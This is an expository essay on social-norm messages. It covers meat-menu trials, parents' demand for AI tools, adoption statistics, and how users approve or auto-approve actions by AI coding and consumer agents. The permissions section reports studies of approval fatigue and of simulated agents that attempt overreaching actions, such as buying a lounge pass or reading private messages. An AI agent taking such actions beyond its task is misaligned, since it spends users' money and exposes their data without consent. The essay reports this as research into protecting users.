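A trend message can work only if the trend is real and people notice the message, believe it, and see it as being about people like them. In the meat trials, at least one of these conditions was often missing.

The behavior itself must have changed, not just the wording of a survey's questions or its choice of respondents. In Aldoh and colleagues' experiment, the two versions contradicted each other, so some participants must have read something untrue. The researchers corrected this afterwards, but a campaign can't. The change must also be large enough to matter to the reader. Regression to the Meat asks why anyone should change their lunch because vegetarians rose from 4% to 10% of the population over twenty years.

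People often don't notice the message. Çoker and colleagues interviewed 155 customers in ten of the cafeterias where the signs were up, and 88 had not seen any. Only three could correctly recall the message about colleagues. People remembered the star stickers that marked the vegetarian dishes better, which suggests the stickers distracted from the message.

Suppose everyone who takes in such a message responds as strongly as the customers in the original café, with a gain of 13 points. If three people in 155 take it in, the gain across all customers is only a quarter of a point, which no trial of this size could detect. This estimate is probably too low, because some people may respond to a sign they can't remember, but it shows how a message that works on attentive readers can have almost no effect in a cafeteria.

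Getting people to read the message was not enough either. Sparkman and colleagues found that a full-width banner on a menu drew no more attention than a small note, but a note in the top left corner that looked like a sticky note drew more. They then tested improved notes on 3,571 meat eaters who chose a dish from an online menu. More people read the improved notes, but none led to more meatless choices than a menu without a note.

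People believe a trend message more readily when they can see the change for themselves. Of the 50 customers who told Çoker and colleagues whether they believed the message, 31 did, and they said they had seen coworkers choosing more meat-free meals. So the message was most credible to people who already knew about the trend and had the least to learn from it. A message about a real trend that is hard to see, such as a change in how people check AI answers at their own desks, would tell readers more that they didn't already know, but they would have less reason to believe it.

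Finally, about a third of participants in the online studies thought the menu notes were aimed at vegetarians rather than at people who eat meat. "Privacy-conscious users are turning off chat history" could have the same problem. People who don't think of themselves as privacy-conscious may ignore it, even though they are the ones it is meant to reach. Wording such as "people who use chatbots at work" would include them.

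### A trend toward caution and a trend away from it

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys tens of thousands of software developers every year, and its results show a trend toward caution about AI. An honest message based on them would be, "Developers are getting more skeptical of AI tools. In 2025, 46% distrusted their accuracy, up from 31% a year earlier."

The increase is large and recent, and it concerns people who see AI errors every day, so it meets several of the conditions. A message about it would suit a code editor, next to the button that accepts a change the AI has proposed, where the developer is already deciding whether to trust the change. But the survey measured distrust, not whether developers read the code before accepting it, and a developer can distrust a tool and still accept its code unread. The message must not claim that more developers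 are checking. Respondents also choose to take part, so the mix of developers may change from year to year. A sender should look up the latest survey before using an old increase.

A campaign aimed at office workers would have less evidence of a trend to use. Programmers quickly see an AI's mistakes when the code fails, so office workers may not think that programmers' doubts apply to a summarized email. No survey seems to have used the same question over several years to track how many ordinary chatbot users check the answers. A company could start one with a single question and would know after a year or two whether it had a trend to report.

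With AI agents, the trend is away from caution, as experienced users turn on auto-approve more often than new ones. An honest message based on this trend might read, "Many people give their agents more freedom as they get used to them. Keep approval on for payments and deletions." The first sentence is true, but it undermines the second by making auto-approve look like what competent people eventually choose. Giving only the instruction would be just as honest and probably safer. The difference between new and experienced users also doesn't show that people in general are becoming less careful. To say that, a sender would need to compare the same kind of user in different years.

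### How a trend away from caution can spread

A trend toward carelessness works through the same mechanisms. Sparkman and Walton say social change can propagate itself, because people who see others change become more willing to change, which others see in turn. Their examples are all improvements, but harmful changes could spread the same way. Someone who expects everyone to soon let agents act unsupervised may see little point in being the last to approve each step. Someone who worried that this was dangerous may take other people's ease with it as evidence that it's safe.

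How far a decline goes depends on how strongly people respond to each round of change. Suppose the share of users who review their agent's actions falls by 5 points for some outside reason, such as a faster product, and each point of decline that people see leads to a further decline of *r* points in the next round. The total decline is then 5 + 5*r* + 5*r*² + ..., which equals 5/(1 − *r*) if *r* is less than 1. That is about 7 points when *r* is 0.3 and 50 points when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the decline continues until hardly anyone is reviewing.

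Nobody has measured *r* for any AI habit. The menu trials suggest that it is small when people learn of a change from a written note, since notes about a growing trend moved orders by at most a percentage point or two. It could be larger when people see their colleagues change, or when the change saves them effort. Approving fewer actions saves work, whereas eating less meat requires giving something up, so convenience favors a trend toward less reviewing.

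Warnings can accidentally contribute to this process. A headline such as "More and more workers let AI agents run unchecked" is a dynamic norm message for the behavior it is meant to discourage, much like the signs about stolen wood in the national park. A warning to users would do better to describe what went wrong when an agent ran unchecked and name the actions that still need a person's approval.

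## When news that others use AI makes people use it more

Economists have measured how much other families' use of AI affects what parents will pay for it, but nobody has measured how fast careless use of AI spreads between people. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues ran the two main experiments in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025; published in PNAS in 2026) with 1,992 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

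### What parents would pay

Each parent named the most money they would give up to get their teenager a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for schoolwork. People who name a high price in a survey normally don't have to pay it, so the researchers used a method that rewards honesty. They picked one parent in 100 and drew a random sum of money. If the parent's price was higher than the sum, the parent got the subscription, and otherwise the parent got the money.

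Suppose a mother values the subscription at $25. If she says $40 and the sum is $30, she gets the subscription when she would rather have the $30. If she says $10 and the sum is $15, she gets $15 when she would rather have the subscription. She can't do better than answering $25. The researchers excluded about half of the participants because they failed a question about this rule.

Each parent named four prices, for cases where 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of other teenagers used AI. The researchers promised to use the price for the case closest to the true rate where the parent lived. In the main experiment, with 993 Americans, the average price went up by $1.83 for every 10-percentage-point rise in other teenagers' use, from roughly $17 at 20% to $28 at 80%, an increase of more than 60%.

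An ordinary headline may well have a smaller effect. Parents saw the four cases together, which can lead them to name higher prices as the percentages rise. No group named a price after reading only one percentage. Because 94.5% of the teenagers already used AI, the prices measure demand for better access and don't show whether a child would start using AI because others had.

### Why warnings changed opinions more than purchases

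All parents in the main experiment read that AI improves students' writing and language work while they use it. A random half also read about a field experiment in which high school students who had used GPT scored nearly 20% lower on quantitative reasoning when they later worked without it. The researchers then offered a small bonus for correctly guessing the result of a similar study of college students' critical thinking. The warning lowered parents' guesses by about 16 points, or 0.43 standard deviations. On average, warned parents expected AI to harm students' skills, while the others expected it to help.

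The warning barely changed what parents would pay. The average price fell by 36 cents, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of $2.55 to a rise of $1.83. But 57% of warned parents said they would prefer that no student use AI, compared with 44% of parents who weren't warned. This contrast may be partly because only the pricing question involved real money.

Of the 993 parents, 458 wanted an end to student AI use but let their own teenager use it. When the researchers asked why, 20% mentioned keeping up with other children, the most common kind of answer. Other parents' positions conflicted less, since about 13% allowed AI only outside schoolwork and 11% said they couldn't control what their teenager did.

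Bursztyn and colleagues compare the parents' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a result that everyone likes less than another possible one. The invented numbers below give the value of each outcome to one parent, who believes that using AI does 10 points of long-term harm to a child but helps the child compete for grades.

| | Other children don't use AI | Other children use AI |
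|---|---|---|
| Own child doesn't use AI | 0 | −18 |
| Own child uses AI | +2 | −10 |

This parent does better by allowing AI, whatever other families do. The advantage is 2 points when other children don't use it and 8 points when they do, which is why demand rises with other families' use. If every parent reasons this way, they all end up at −10 when they could have had 0. If the long-term harm were 11 instead of 10, allowing AI would still be better in both columns, but a ban would become more attractive.

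A greater harm should nevertheless lower the price a parent is willing to pay, but the formal model allows for a second effect that could offset this. It assumes that a child's skills are worth less when other people are less skilled, so protecting one child's skills is less worthwhile if AI erodes everyone's. Under the model, demand could therefore rise, fall or stay the same after a warning. This means the steady prices are consistent with the model but don't test it. The model does clearly predict that a warning will increase support for a ban, and support did increase.

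The warning did reduce demand in the second experiment, which repeated the procedure with 999 parents but left out the sentence about AI's benefits. It cut the average price by $4.22, or about a fifth, and made parents about a third less responsive to other teenagers' use. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that parents worry less about their child falling behind when nobody has just mentioned the benefits. The second experiment also included British and Canadian parents, who may have responded differently. Outside the experiment, parents rarely hear a warning on its own, because AI companies constantly advertise the benefits.

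### Learning from others or keeping up with them

Parents might also pay more because they take other families' use as a sign that AI is good. If so, parents who think AI use is widespread should rate AI more highly and be less inclined to support banning it. Bursztyn and colleagues asked 200 parents to imagine that either 20% or 80% of teenagers used AI. Support for a ban was 2 points higher in the 80% case, but with so few parents, the true difference could be anywhere from 11 points lower to 16 points higher.

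They then ran a better test with 674 American parents, who read that about 40% or about 80% of teenagers in a sample from their state used AI. Parents who read the higher figure later gave estimates of teenage use in their state that were 15 points higher than the other parents' estimates. Yet they rated the subscription only 0.18 points better on a scale from 1 to 10, and their support for a ban was only 3 points lower. Both differences could easily be chance. Parents who read the higher figure also did not consider AI literacy more important for their teenager's future than the other parents did.

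This is fairly good evidence that the parents were responding to competition. But more than nine in ten parents in the two main experiments had already used AI, so they had little to learn from other people's choices. Someone who has never used an AI agent might learn more from hearing that colleagues trust one.

The last test also allows a rough estimate of a news story's possible effect. If a figure in the news raised a parent's estimate of other teenagers' use by 15 points, and prices responded as they did in the main experiment, the parent would pay about $2.75 more, or 12% of the average price. This amount is calculated rather than measured, because the researchers did not ask these parents to name a price.

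### Less regret when everyone uses AI

Knowing that others use AI can also make using it feel safer. Kornowicz and colleagues described an imagined office to 245 people. In every version, the new analyst's report disappointed the client, and participants rated their regret from 1 to 5. When the analyst had used AI, average regret was 4.3 if colleagues or the manager usually asked a senior analyst, and 3.9 if they usually used AI. When the analyst had asked the senior analyst, average regret was between 3.1 and 3.4 in every version.

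The office norm mainly affected people who had chosen AI. It reduced their regret, though they still regretted their choice more than people who had asked a colleague did. A worker who expects less regret has less reason to check an AI report before sending it, even though the report is just as likely to contain errors when the whole office uses AI.

The result is more encouraging for anyone who prefers to ask a person. Participants did not feel more regret about asking the senior analyst when everyone else used AI. But the scenario left out deadlines. In a real office, asking a person may be slower, and a manager might mind.

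### Adoption statistics as norm messages

News organizations and companies often publish figures on how many people use AI. Few of them intend the figures as a descriptive norm message, but readers still learn what others do. Fortune (2026), for example, reported a survey in which most teenagers used AI for schoolwork, along with a warning that the risks of generative AI in children's education outweigh its benefits. A parent who reads the article gets much the same information as the warned parents in the experiment. If the results carry over, the parent will favor school rules more and will be about as willing to buy a subscription as before, or more willing.

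The norm that a message conveys depends heavily on which figure it uses. A Gallup (2026) poll found that in August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% used it a few times a week or more, and 16% used it daily. A reader who saw only the 53% figure would conclude that most people use AI at work, while one who saw only the 16% figure would conclude that few people rely on it. The Agile Brand Guide's *AI Is Now First Instinct for 51% of Employees* (2026), on a website for marketers, used another company's survey for a headline that makes turning to AI sound like the normal way to work. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reported an earlier Gallup poll as a trend, which makes it a dynamic norm message.

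Figures for businesses vary even more. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares estimates from the consulting firm McKinsey, from Ramp, which tracks companies' spending, and from the US Census Bureau. The table shows the McKinsey and Ramp estimates with the latest Census figure, from *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Share using AI | Whose use it describes | What counts as use |
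|---|---|---|
| Nearly 90% | Organizations of 1,719 survey respondents in 97 countries, over a third of them at organizations with revenue above $1 billion | Regular use in at least one business function |
| 55.9% | US businesses whose payments Ramp can see | Any payment for an AI product in September 2026 |
| 25.0% | US establishments in a Census Bureau survey | Use in any business function |

A small bakery's owner would think the business was far behind after reading the first figure, but in the majority after reading the Census figure. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) summarized Ramp's figure as "more than half of all businesses," with a note further down that readers should check how well the data represent the country.

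The word "another" can also change the norm. Lichtenberg writes that 25.0% of establishments use AI and that "another 28.2%" expect to within six months, which suggests that about 53% soon will. But the 28.2% almost certainly includes establishments that already use AI, so the expected norm is about 28%. Lichtenberg also reports that current use is 2.3 points higher than firms predicted six months earlier, so they had predicted 22.7%. At that time, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put actual use at 17% to 20%, so the prediction must have counted existing users.

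A headline about AI adoption can also reduce the pressure to use AI if readers had assumed a higher figure, but a safety campaign can avoid the risk of increasing use by leaving adoption figures out of its warnings. "Most of your colleagues already use AI, so check its answers" puts social pressure on readers to use AI but only instructs them to be careful.

### Rules and pledges that apply to everyone at once

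When people use AI mainly because others do, a campaign that asks individuals to hold back puts them at a disadvantage if they comply. Bursztyn and colleagues instead recommend collective action, such as coordinating decisions about adoption or having schools provide structured AI tools. The warning in their main experiment raised support for ending student AI use by 13 points, so the same information may have more effect at a school board meeting than in a message to individual parents.

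Schools can set rules for using AI without banning it. Bursztyn and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI tutor that guided students through problems, instead of giving them answers, helped while they used it and did little or no harm afterwards. In Child Trends' *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI* (2026), 57.6% of parents of middle and high school students wanted schools to include responsible use of AI in all classes. Campos and Singleton (2026) surveyed American school principals and found that policies, teacher training and guidance had lagged behind the spread of AI.

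The best evidence that people value collective restraint more than individual restraint comes from social media. In experiments with college students, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) found that many active users of TikTok and Instagram would prefer the platforms not to exist (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*). According to a research brief on an earlier version of the paper, users wanted $59 to leave TikTok if others stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone to leave, themselves included. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10.

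The comparison with AI is imperfect. Much of the appeal of a social network comes from the other people on it, so a student has little left to miss if everyone leaves TikTok. Students who gave up AI as a class would still lose help with their homework, so parents may be less enthusiastic about a joint commitment on AI than these students were about leaving TikTok.

Where no school or employer can set a rule, people can make a conditional commitment, a promise that takes effect only if enough others make it too. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter work this way, charging backers only if a project reaches its goal. Suppose a class has 30 families. Six will keep their children off AI whatever happens, nine will do so if at least 10 other families do, eight if at least 20 others do, and seven never will. Without coordination, only the first six will do it, because the next nine are waiting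 for at least 10. If all the families can sign a pledge that takes effect at 20 signatures, 23 will sign, which is enough to meet every signer's condition.

Signing early is safe because a family gives up nothing if the pledge fails. The threshold must still suit the group. If it were 10 signatures, the eight families who want 20 others to hold back would not sign, and the pledge would cover only 15 families. An organizer could find a suitable number by asking parents how many others would have to hold back before they would do the same, much as Bursztyn and colleagues asked about four levels of use.

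The pledge works in this example because the families are happy to hold back once enough others do. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each parent would still gain by secretly breaking the pledge, and homework is hard to monitor. If three of the 23 families broke the pledge and the others found out, the eight more hesitant families would no longer have 20 others with them and might give up as well. Some evidence suggests that many parents resemble those in the pledge example. In the experiment with 200 parents, a majority said they would be unlikely to let their child use AI if no one else in the class did, though the question was hypothetical and parents may overestimate their restraint.

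Nobody seems to have tested a threshold pledge about AI, so the case for one rests on the parents' answers and the social media experiments. A trial could randomly assign classes to an ordinary or a conditional pledge, then compare how many families sign and how their children use AI a few months later. A pledge among competing workers, such as freelance translators who promise to check every machine-made sentence, would probably need to cover most of the market, because clients could otherwise hire cheaper translators who had not signed.

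## Messages about agent permission settings

People can make the AI agents they use safer, without waiting for others to join a pledge, by changing how much an agent may do before it has to ask for approval. A message about what other users do might encourage this. Nobody seems to have tested such a message, so predictions have to rely on records of how people use agents, studies of why they stop reading approval prompts, and experiments with security settings on Facebook.

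### What a permission setting decides

When a programmer asks Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to fix a bug, the agent may read files, edit them and run commands on the programmer's computer. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose secrets, even when the finished code shows no sign of it. The permission setting determines which of these steps need the programmer's approval first.

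With manual approval, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file. Users can write rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, or turn on bypass mode, which removes all prompts. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from August, new sessions for most individual and team subscribers would start in auto mode, in which an AI model checks actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Bypass mode and auto mode are both forms of auto-approve, but only auto mode includes a check.

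Consumer agents handle errands such as booking a taxi or answering email, so their settings cover different risks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 US residents from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day that included a trip to the airport. The agent attempted 11 actions that the day's tasks required and 7 that went too far, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

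Some participants approved or refused each action themselves. For others, an AI model let routine actions through and passed the rest to the participant. The remaining participants began by choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data.

### What users do when an agent asks

Claude Code users approve nearly every request. Anthropic put the share at 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and at 97% in its August announcement. Experienced users also see fewer prompts to begin with. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of them, and the figure passed 40% by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with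 around 10 sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop.)

Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check actions beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but an agent that doesn't stop for approval probably does more in each turn, which gives users more to interrupt. Many interruptions also have little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

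A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are harmless. Suppose a user would want to refuse 30 of an agent's 1,000 requests. A perfect reviewer approves 97%, someone who reads only half of the requests approves 98.5%, and someone who clicks yes without reading approves 100%. It is hard to tell these people apart by their approval rates. Claude Code users are more selective about plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent asks them to approve.

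A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who refuses it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt's text changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in the session, and about 5% when they had already seen 50 or more prompts. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, so the figures may overstate how careless real users are and how much their refusals decline over a session. Anthropic also published the figures to support its new default. Still, 13.6% is so low that real users probably miss many dangerous commands too.

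Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. On these figures, a campaign that persuaded people to switch from auto mode to approving every step by hand would make many of them less safe. People in bypass mode have the most to gain because they have no check at all. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Why people stop reviewing

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved by default. Familiarity was the main reason. One programmer worried about permissions at first but then noticed that the requests were all similar. "So after that, I stopped caring," the programmer said. Others had more requests than they could read, or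 had a deadline in three hours.

Salerno and colleagues warn software makers not to treat repeated approval as a preference, since it may come from fatigue. The same warning applies to norm messages, because telling users that others approve nearly everything may present the effects of fatigue as a deliberate choice.

Something similar happens when people review the code that agents write. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient overall. Some may have learned, correctly, which agents' work they could trust, but the drop in comments suggests that reviewers also looked less closely.

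Knowing about the risks does not seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, and 73% knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents. Of those, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of developers who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show causation, and reading about incidents probably doesn't make anyone careless, but the results give little reason to expect that frightening stories alone will make people read permission prompts.

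Asking people to decide in advance did not help them reject overreaching requests in Yan's experiment. Participants who set standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them later. They approved 133 of the 199 overreaching requests they saw, or 67%. Participants who decided on every action approved 40%, and those with an AI model handling routine actions approved 46%.

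The most cautious people might have chosen "never", which would exclude them from the 67%, but that cannot explain the whole difference. When the count includes actions that the rules blocked or allowed automatically, 60% of overreaching actions still went through in the group with rules. Some of these actions may have been welcome, since all 31 people who were asked whether the agent could call the airport and confirm the flight agreed. The day was also a simulation, and Yan added later recruits only to the group with rules. Still, a message that most people tell their agents to ask first would promote a choice that people already make and that protected them poorly.

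### Four true messages

Anthropic's figures support messages that pull in opposite directions. The predictions below are inferences from research on other behaviors.

| Message | What it makes look normal | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Users approve 97% of the requests their agents make." | Saying yes | Less careful reading |
| "Experienced users skip approvals in over 40% of sessions, about twice the rate of beginners." | Auto-approve, as a sign of skill | More auto-approve, mostly among beginners |
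| "Experienced users interrupt their agents nearly twice as often as beginners." | Watching the agent work | Slightly more watching |
| "Three in four sessions start with bypass mode off." | Keeping some check in place | Slightly less use of bypass mode |

The first message has the same fault as the signs about stolen wood in the national park. It makes refusing seem odd to users, though it is useful to the people who design permission prompts because it suggests that the prompts are not working. The second message leaves out that auto mode and bypass mode offer very different protection.

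The third message encourages people to watch the agent, but it could reassure them that auto-approve is safe as long as they do. Interrupting an agent does not restore a file it has already deleted, and experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interrupting.

The last message comes from Anthropic's finding that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. It tells people that most sessions start in a safer mode, and it names one setting that a person can change in a few seconds. Switching to auto mode also causes little inconvenience, since the agent still works without constant prompts. The wording has to be narrow, however, because nearly half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written rules letting certain commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. "Three in four sessions have permission checks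 on" would therefore make users' behavior look safer than it is.

Every figure in the table dates from before auto mode became the default or from the time of the announcement, so anyone sending these messages would need newer figures.

### How the same behavior yields opposite norms

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, typed instructions that can do nearly anything on a computer. So most sessions start with bypass mode off, but most users have at some time turned off prompts for shell commands. Someone who did so in one session out of a hundred counts fully toward the 62% and hardly at all toward the 25%. The two figures also cover slightly different actions, which a reader of a short message would not notice.

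Counting prompts instead of people has a similar effect. If each user had an independent 3% chance of refusing each request, 78% of those who saw 50 requests would refuse at least one (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). "Most users have refused a request" and "users approve 97% of requests" could then both be true. In practice, refusals probably cluster among a few wary people, so the share of users who have ever refused could be lower, and only the agent's maker could count it.

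Grouping several behaviors together can turn a minority into a majority. Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked developers about seven types of agent action, and 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was lower for each type alone, including 36% for going online or using connected services and 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files. A campaign could truthfully say that most developers often approve some types of request without close review, or that only about one in five often does so for requests to read sensitive files.

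Small differences in wording can also change which norm a message conveys. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, while 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully. A message could present caution as the norm or as a minority habit depending on which figure it cites, though both come from the same respondents.

The same numbers can convey different norms depending on how they are framed. Anthropic presented the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns as a sign of active monitoring. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, described the same rise as slight and noted that even experienced users let more than 90% of the work proceed without interruption.

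In Yan's experiment, the design of the permission system changed participants' behavior. When participants had to decide on every action, 65% refused to let the agent read their private messages. Among the 35 people with standing rules, 19 let it read them, 17 by approving the request and 2 through an "allow" rule. The message "Most people say no" would therefore have been accurate for only the first version of the product. A norm measured under one permission system may be out of date after a redesign.

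The best unit for a statistic is usually the one that matches the reader's decision. Someone about to start a session is choosing how that session will run, so the share of sessions that use a setting is more relevant than the share of people who have ever tried it. For someone deciding whether to approve a request to read a password file, the relevant figure is how often others approve that kind of request.

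### What experiments with security settings found

In the closest large experiment, Sauvik Das and colleagues showed 50,000 Facebook users one of eight announcements about three security features, such as Login Notifications (*Increasing security sensitivity with social proof*, 2014). One announcement was plain, and the other seven mentioned other people's use of the features in different ways. Giving just the number of friends who used the features worked best, leading 37% more viewers to explore them than the plain announcement did.

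Among people who explored, however, those who had seen a message about others were no more likely to adopt a feature. Suppose the plain announcement leads 100 of every 1,000 viewers to explore and 20 to adopt. The message about friends would lead 137 to explore and about 27 to adopt, which is about the same share of explorers. A message about agent permissions should therefore open the right setting directly, and the text beside that setting should explain why it matters.

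In *The paranoia-disaffiliation hypothesis*, Das describes a later analysis of Facebook data on two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. For the vast majority of people, having some friends who used it was associated with lower adoption than having fewer such friends. The influence became positive only when many friends used it.

Das suspects that early users of security features seem paranoid, so other people conclude that the features are not for them. In a workplace study that Das cites, employees who needlessly encrypted email, such as a question about lunch, seemed paranoid to their colleagues. The negative pattern is surprising because friends tend to resemble one another, which would normally make users of a feature cluster together. Nobody had tested Das's explanation in a randomized experiment.

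This is a reason to be wary of citing small numbers in messages about agent permissions. "Three of your colleagues keep approvals on" might make caution look like a personal quirk, and many readers wouldn't see themselves as "security-conscious users." It would be safer to wait until a large number of ordinary users keep approvals on, and then cite that number.

Messages can also report advice instead of behavior. In Krsek, Wenzel and colleagues' *To Self-Persuade or be Persuaded* (2022), 104 Facebook users chose 14 security and privacy settings. One group saw options recommended by experts, another saw options recommended by members of the public, a third saw Facebook's defaults, and a fourth saw no suggestions. People who saw the experts' or the public's recommendations chose the recommended options significantly more often than people in the other two groups did. The experts' recommendations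 were not followed significantly more often than the public's, but with about 26 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference.

The public's suggestions were recommendations, which are closer to an injunctive norm than to a report of what people do. This makes the result useful for agents, where common behavior is often careless, because a sender can truthfully say what experts or other users recommend without revealing how few people follow the advice. Krsek and colleagues also found that participants who first wrote down their thoughts about a setting followed suggestions less, but were more likely to choose a setting more private than Facebook's default. For a rare and important choice, such as giving an agent access to a bank account, brief reflection might protect people better than any statement about others.

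### Which message to try first

The message about bypass mode is the best one to try first. A coding agent should show it only to people who are about to start a session in that mode. It might read, "Three in four sessions start with bypass mode off. Auto mode also works without constant prompts, and it blocks commands that look dangerous." A button beside it would switch to auto mode. Other users should not see the message, because they would learn that a quarter of sessions run with no checks, and some of them might then use bypass mode more.

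The effect will probably be small. Evidence from other norm messages suggests that a single line might change the behavior of one user in a hundred. People who still choose bypass mode after Anthropic has offered auto mode may have firm reasons, and experienced users may dismiss a figure that includes beginners. A figure for users with similar experience would be more convincing if it also showed that most of them keep bypass mode off. The message also has to change more users' behavior than the same text without its first sentence, because the offer of a convenient alternative may account for the whole effect.

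For people who approve actions by hand, better prompts would probably help more than any message about what other users do. Testers refused dangerous commands at a rate 12 percentage points higher early in a session than after 50 prompts. If the number of prompts caused even half of that difference, showing fewer prompts would have a far larger effect than most norm messages do. People would also soon skip a line about other users if it appeared in every prompt.

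Fewer prompts may not be enough to make users more careful, though. In Yan's experiment, participants whose agent showed them only 10 of its 18 actions were no stricter about overreaching requests than those who saw all 18. A day of 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to set in, but the information in a prompt probably matters too. Salerno and colleagues suggest showing whether an action can be undone, and asking for extra confirmation when it can't. Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands and requests for secrets, perhaps because they were used to checking something concrete.

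Agents could also ask users to approve larger decisions. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they engage more when they can see what the agent is trying to do. They may reject plans because they dislike the approach rather than because they see a danger, so an agent's maker would have to test whether asking users to approve plans also helps them spot harmful steps.

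Messages about consumer agents need different data, because the published usage records come mainly from software development. Yan's groups of 34 to 44 people are too small to support a claim about what most people do. A larger survey might find usable norms, since people seem to largely agree about what an agent should see. In Wu, Yang and colleagues' *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), 205 people decided which data an agent could use for various tasks, and their choices were often similar. A model with no record of a person's earlier decisions predicted 66.9% of their choices correctly.

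Participants in that study also often granted too much access or too little, so the majority's choice may not be safe. Until a maker has a reliable figure showing that most users choose a safe setting, its consumer agent would do better to give a specific message when it requests access, such as "This will let the agent read all your private messages. Your task doesn't need them."

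## Training opt-outs and safe defaults

A company can also protect people without persuading them, by changing a default, the setting that applies when a person chooses nothing. For example, a chatbot's maker that wants fewer private conversations in its training data could tell users how many others have opted out, or it could leave training off until a user turns it on. The message affects only users who notice it, agree with it and find the setting. The default also affects people who never open the settings page, so it usually changes the outcome for far more of them. It also needs a stronger justification, because it decides for people who may not know they had a choice.

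### Why people keep the default

Organ donation is the usual example of how defaults affect behavior. According to *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), sign-up rates are in the high nineties in countries where people must opt out to avoid being donors, and far lower where they must opt in to become donors. Countries differ in many other ways, so this comparison makes the effect of defaults look more certain than it is, but experiments also find that defaults influence choices.

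Jachimowicz and colleagues describe three reasons why people keep defaults. Keeping the default takes no effort, people read it as a recommendation from whoever set it, and they come to treat it as something they already have, so changing it feels like giving something up. All three could apply to ChatGPT's training setting, which OpenAI named "Improve the model for everyone." A user has to find the setting to turn it off, and the name makes doing so sound a little selfish.

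In four experiments, *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) found that defaults had a larger advantage when people decided quickly, and little or none when they took longer. Someone who signs up for a chatbot at midnight to finish an essay is deciding quickly, so the default training setting probably has more influence on their choice.

It is less clear which reason matters most. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters judge how strongly each reason was likely to apply in each study they reviewed, given the study's design. Defaults had larger effects where the raters thought people would see them as a recommendation (by 0.32 standard deviations for each point on the raters' scale from 0 to 2) or as the status quo (by 0.31). Effort made no measurable difference, but few of the studies varied it. Governments do vary the effort of opting out. Chile once let people who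 didn't want to be donors tick a box when renewing their identity card, and later required a notarized statement.

### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons of opt-out with opt-in, covering 73,675 people. The average effect was d = 0.68, and in yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people choosing it by about 27 percentage points. Field and laboratory studies gave similar results. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices than on others and seemed to have smaller effects on environmental ones. Ten comparisons showed no clear effect, and in two, fewer people chose the option when it was the default.

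The researchers checked for publication bias and concluded that, if anything, the literature was missing studies with large effects. That check assumes results should scatter evenly around the average, and they warn that one of their tests is unreliable when effects vary as much as these do.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, applied a more demanding correction to a large collection of studies of nudges, small changes in how people encounter a choice. The estimated effect of nudges that provide information, the group closest to norm messages, fell from 0.25 to 0.00. The estimate for nudges that change the structure of the choice, a group that includes defaults, fell from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 when the analysis used only the most precise estimate from each study. The evidence for and against a real effect in this second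 group was evenly balanced in the first analysis and about three to one in favor in the second.

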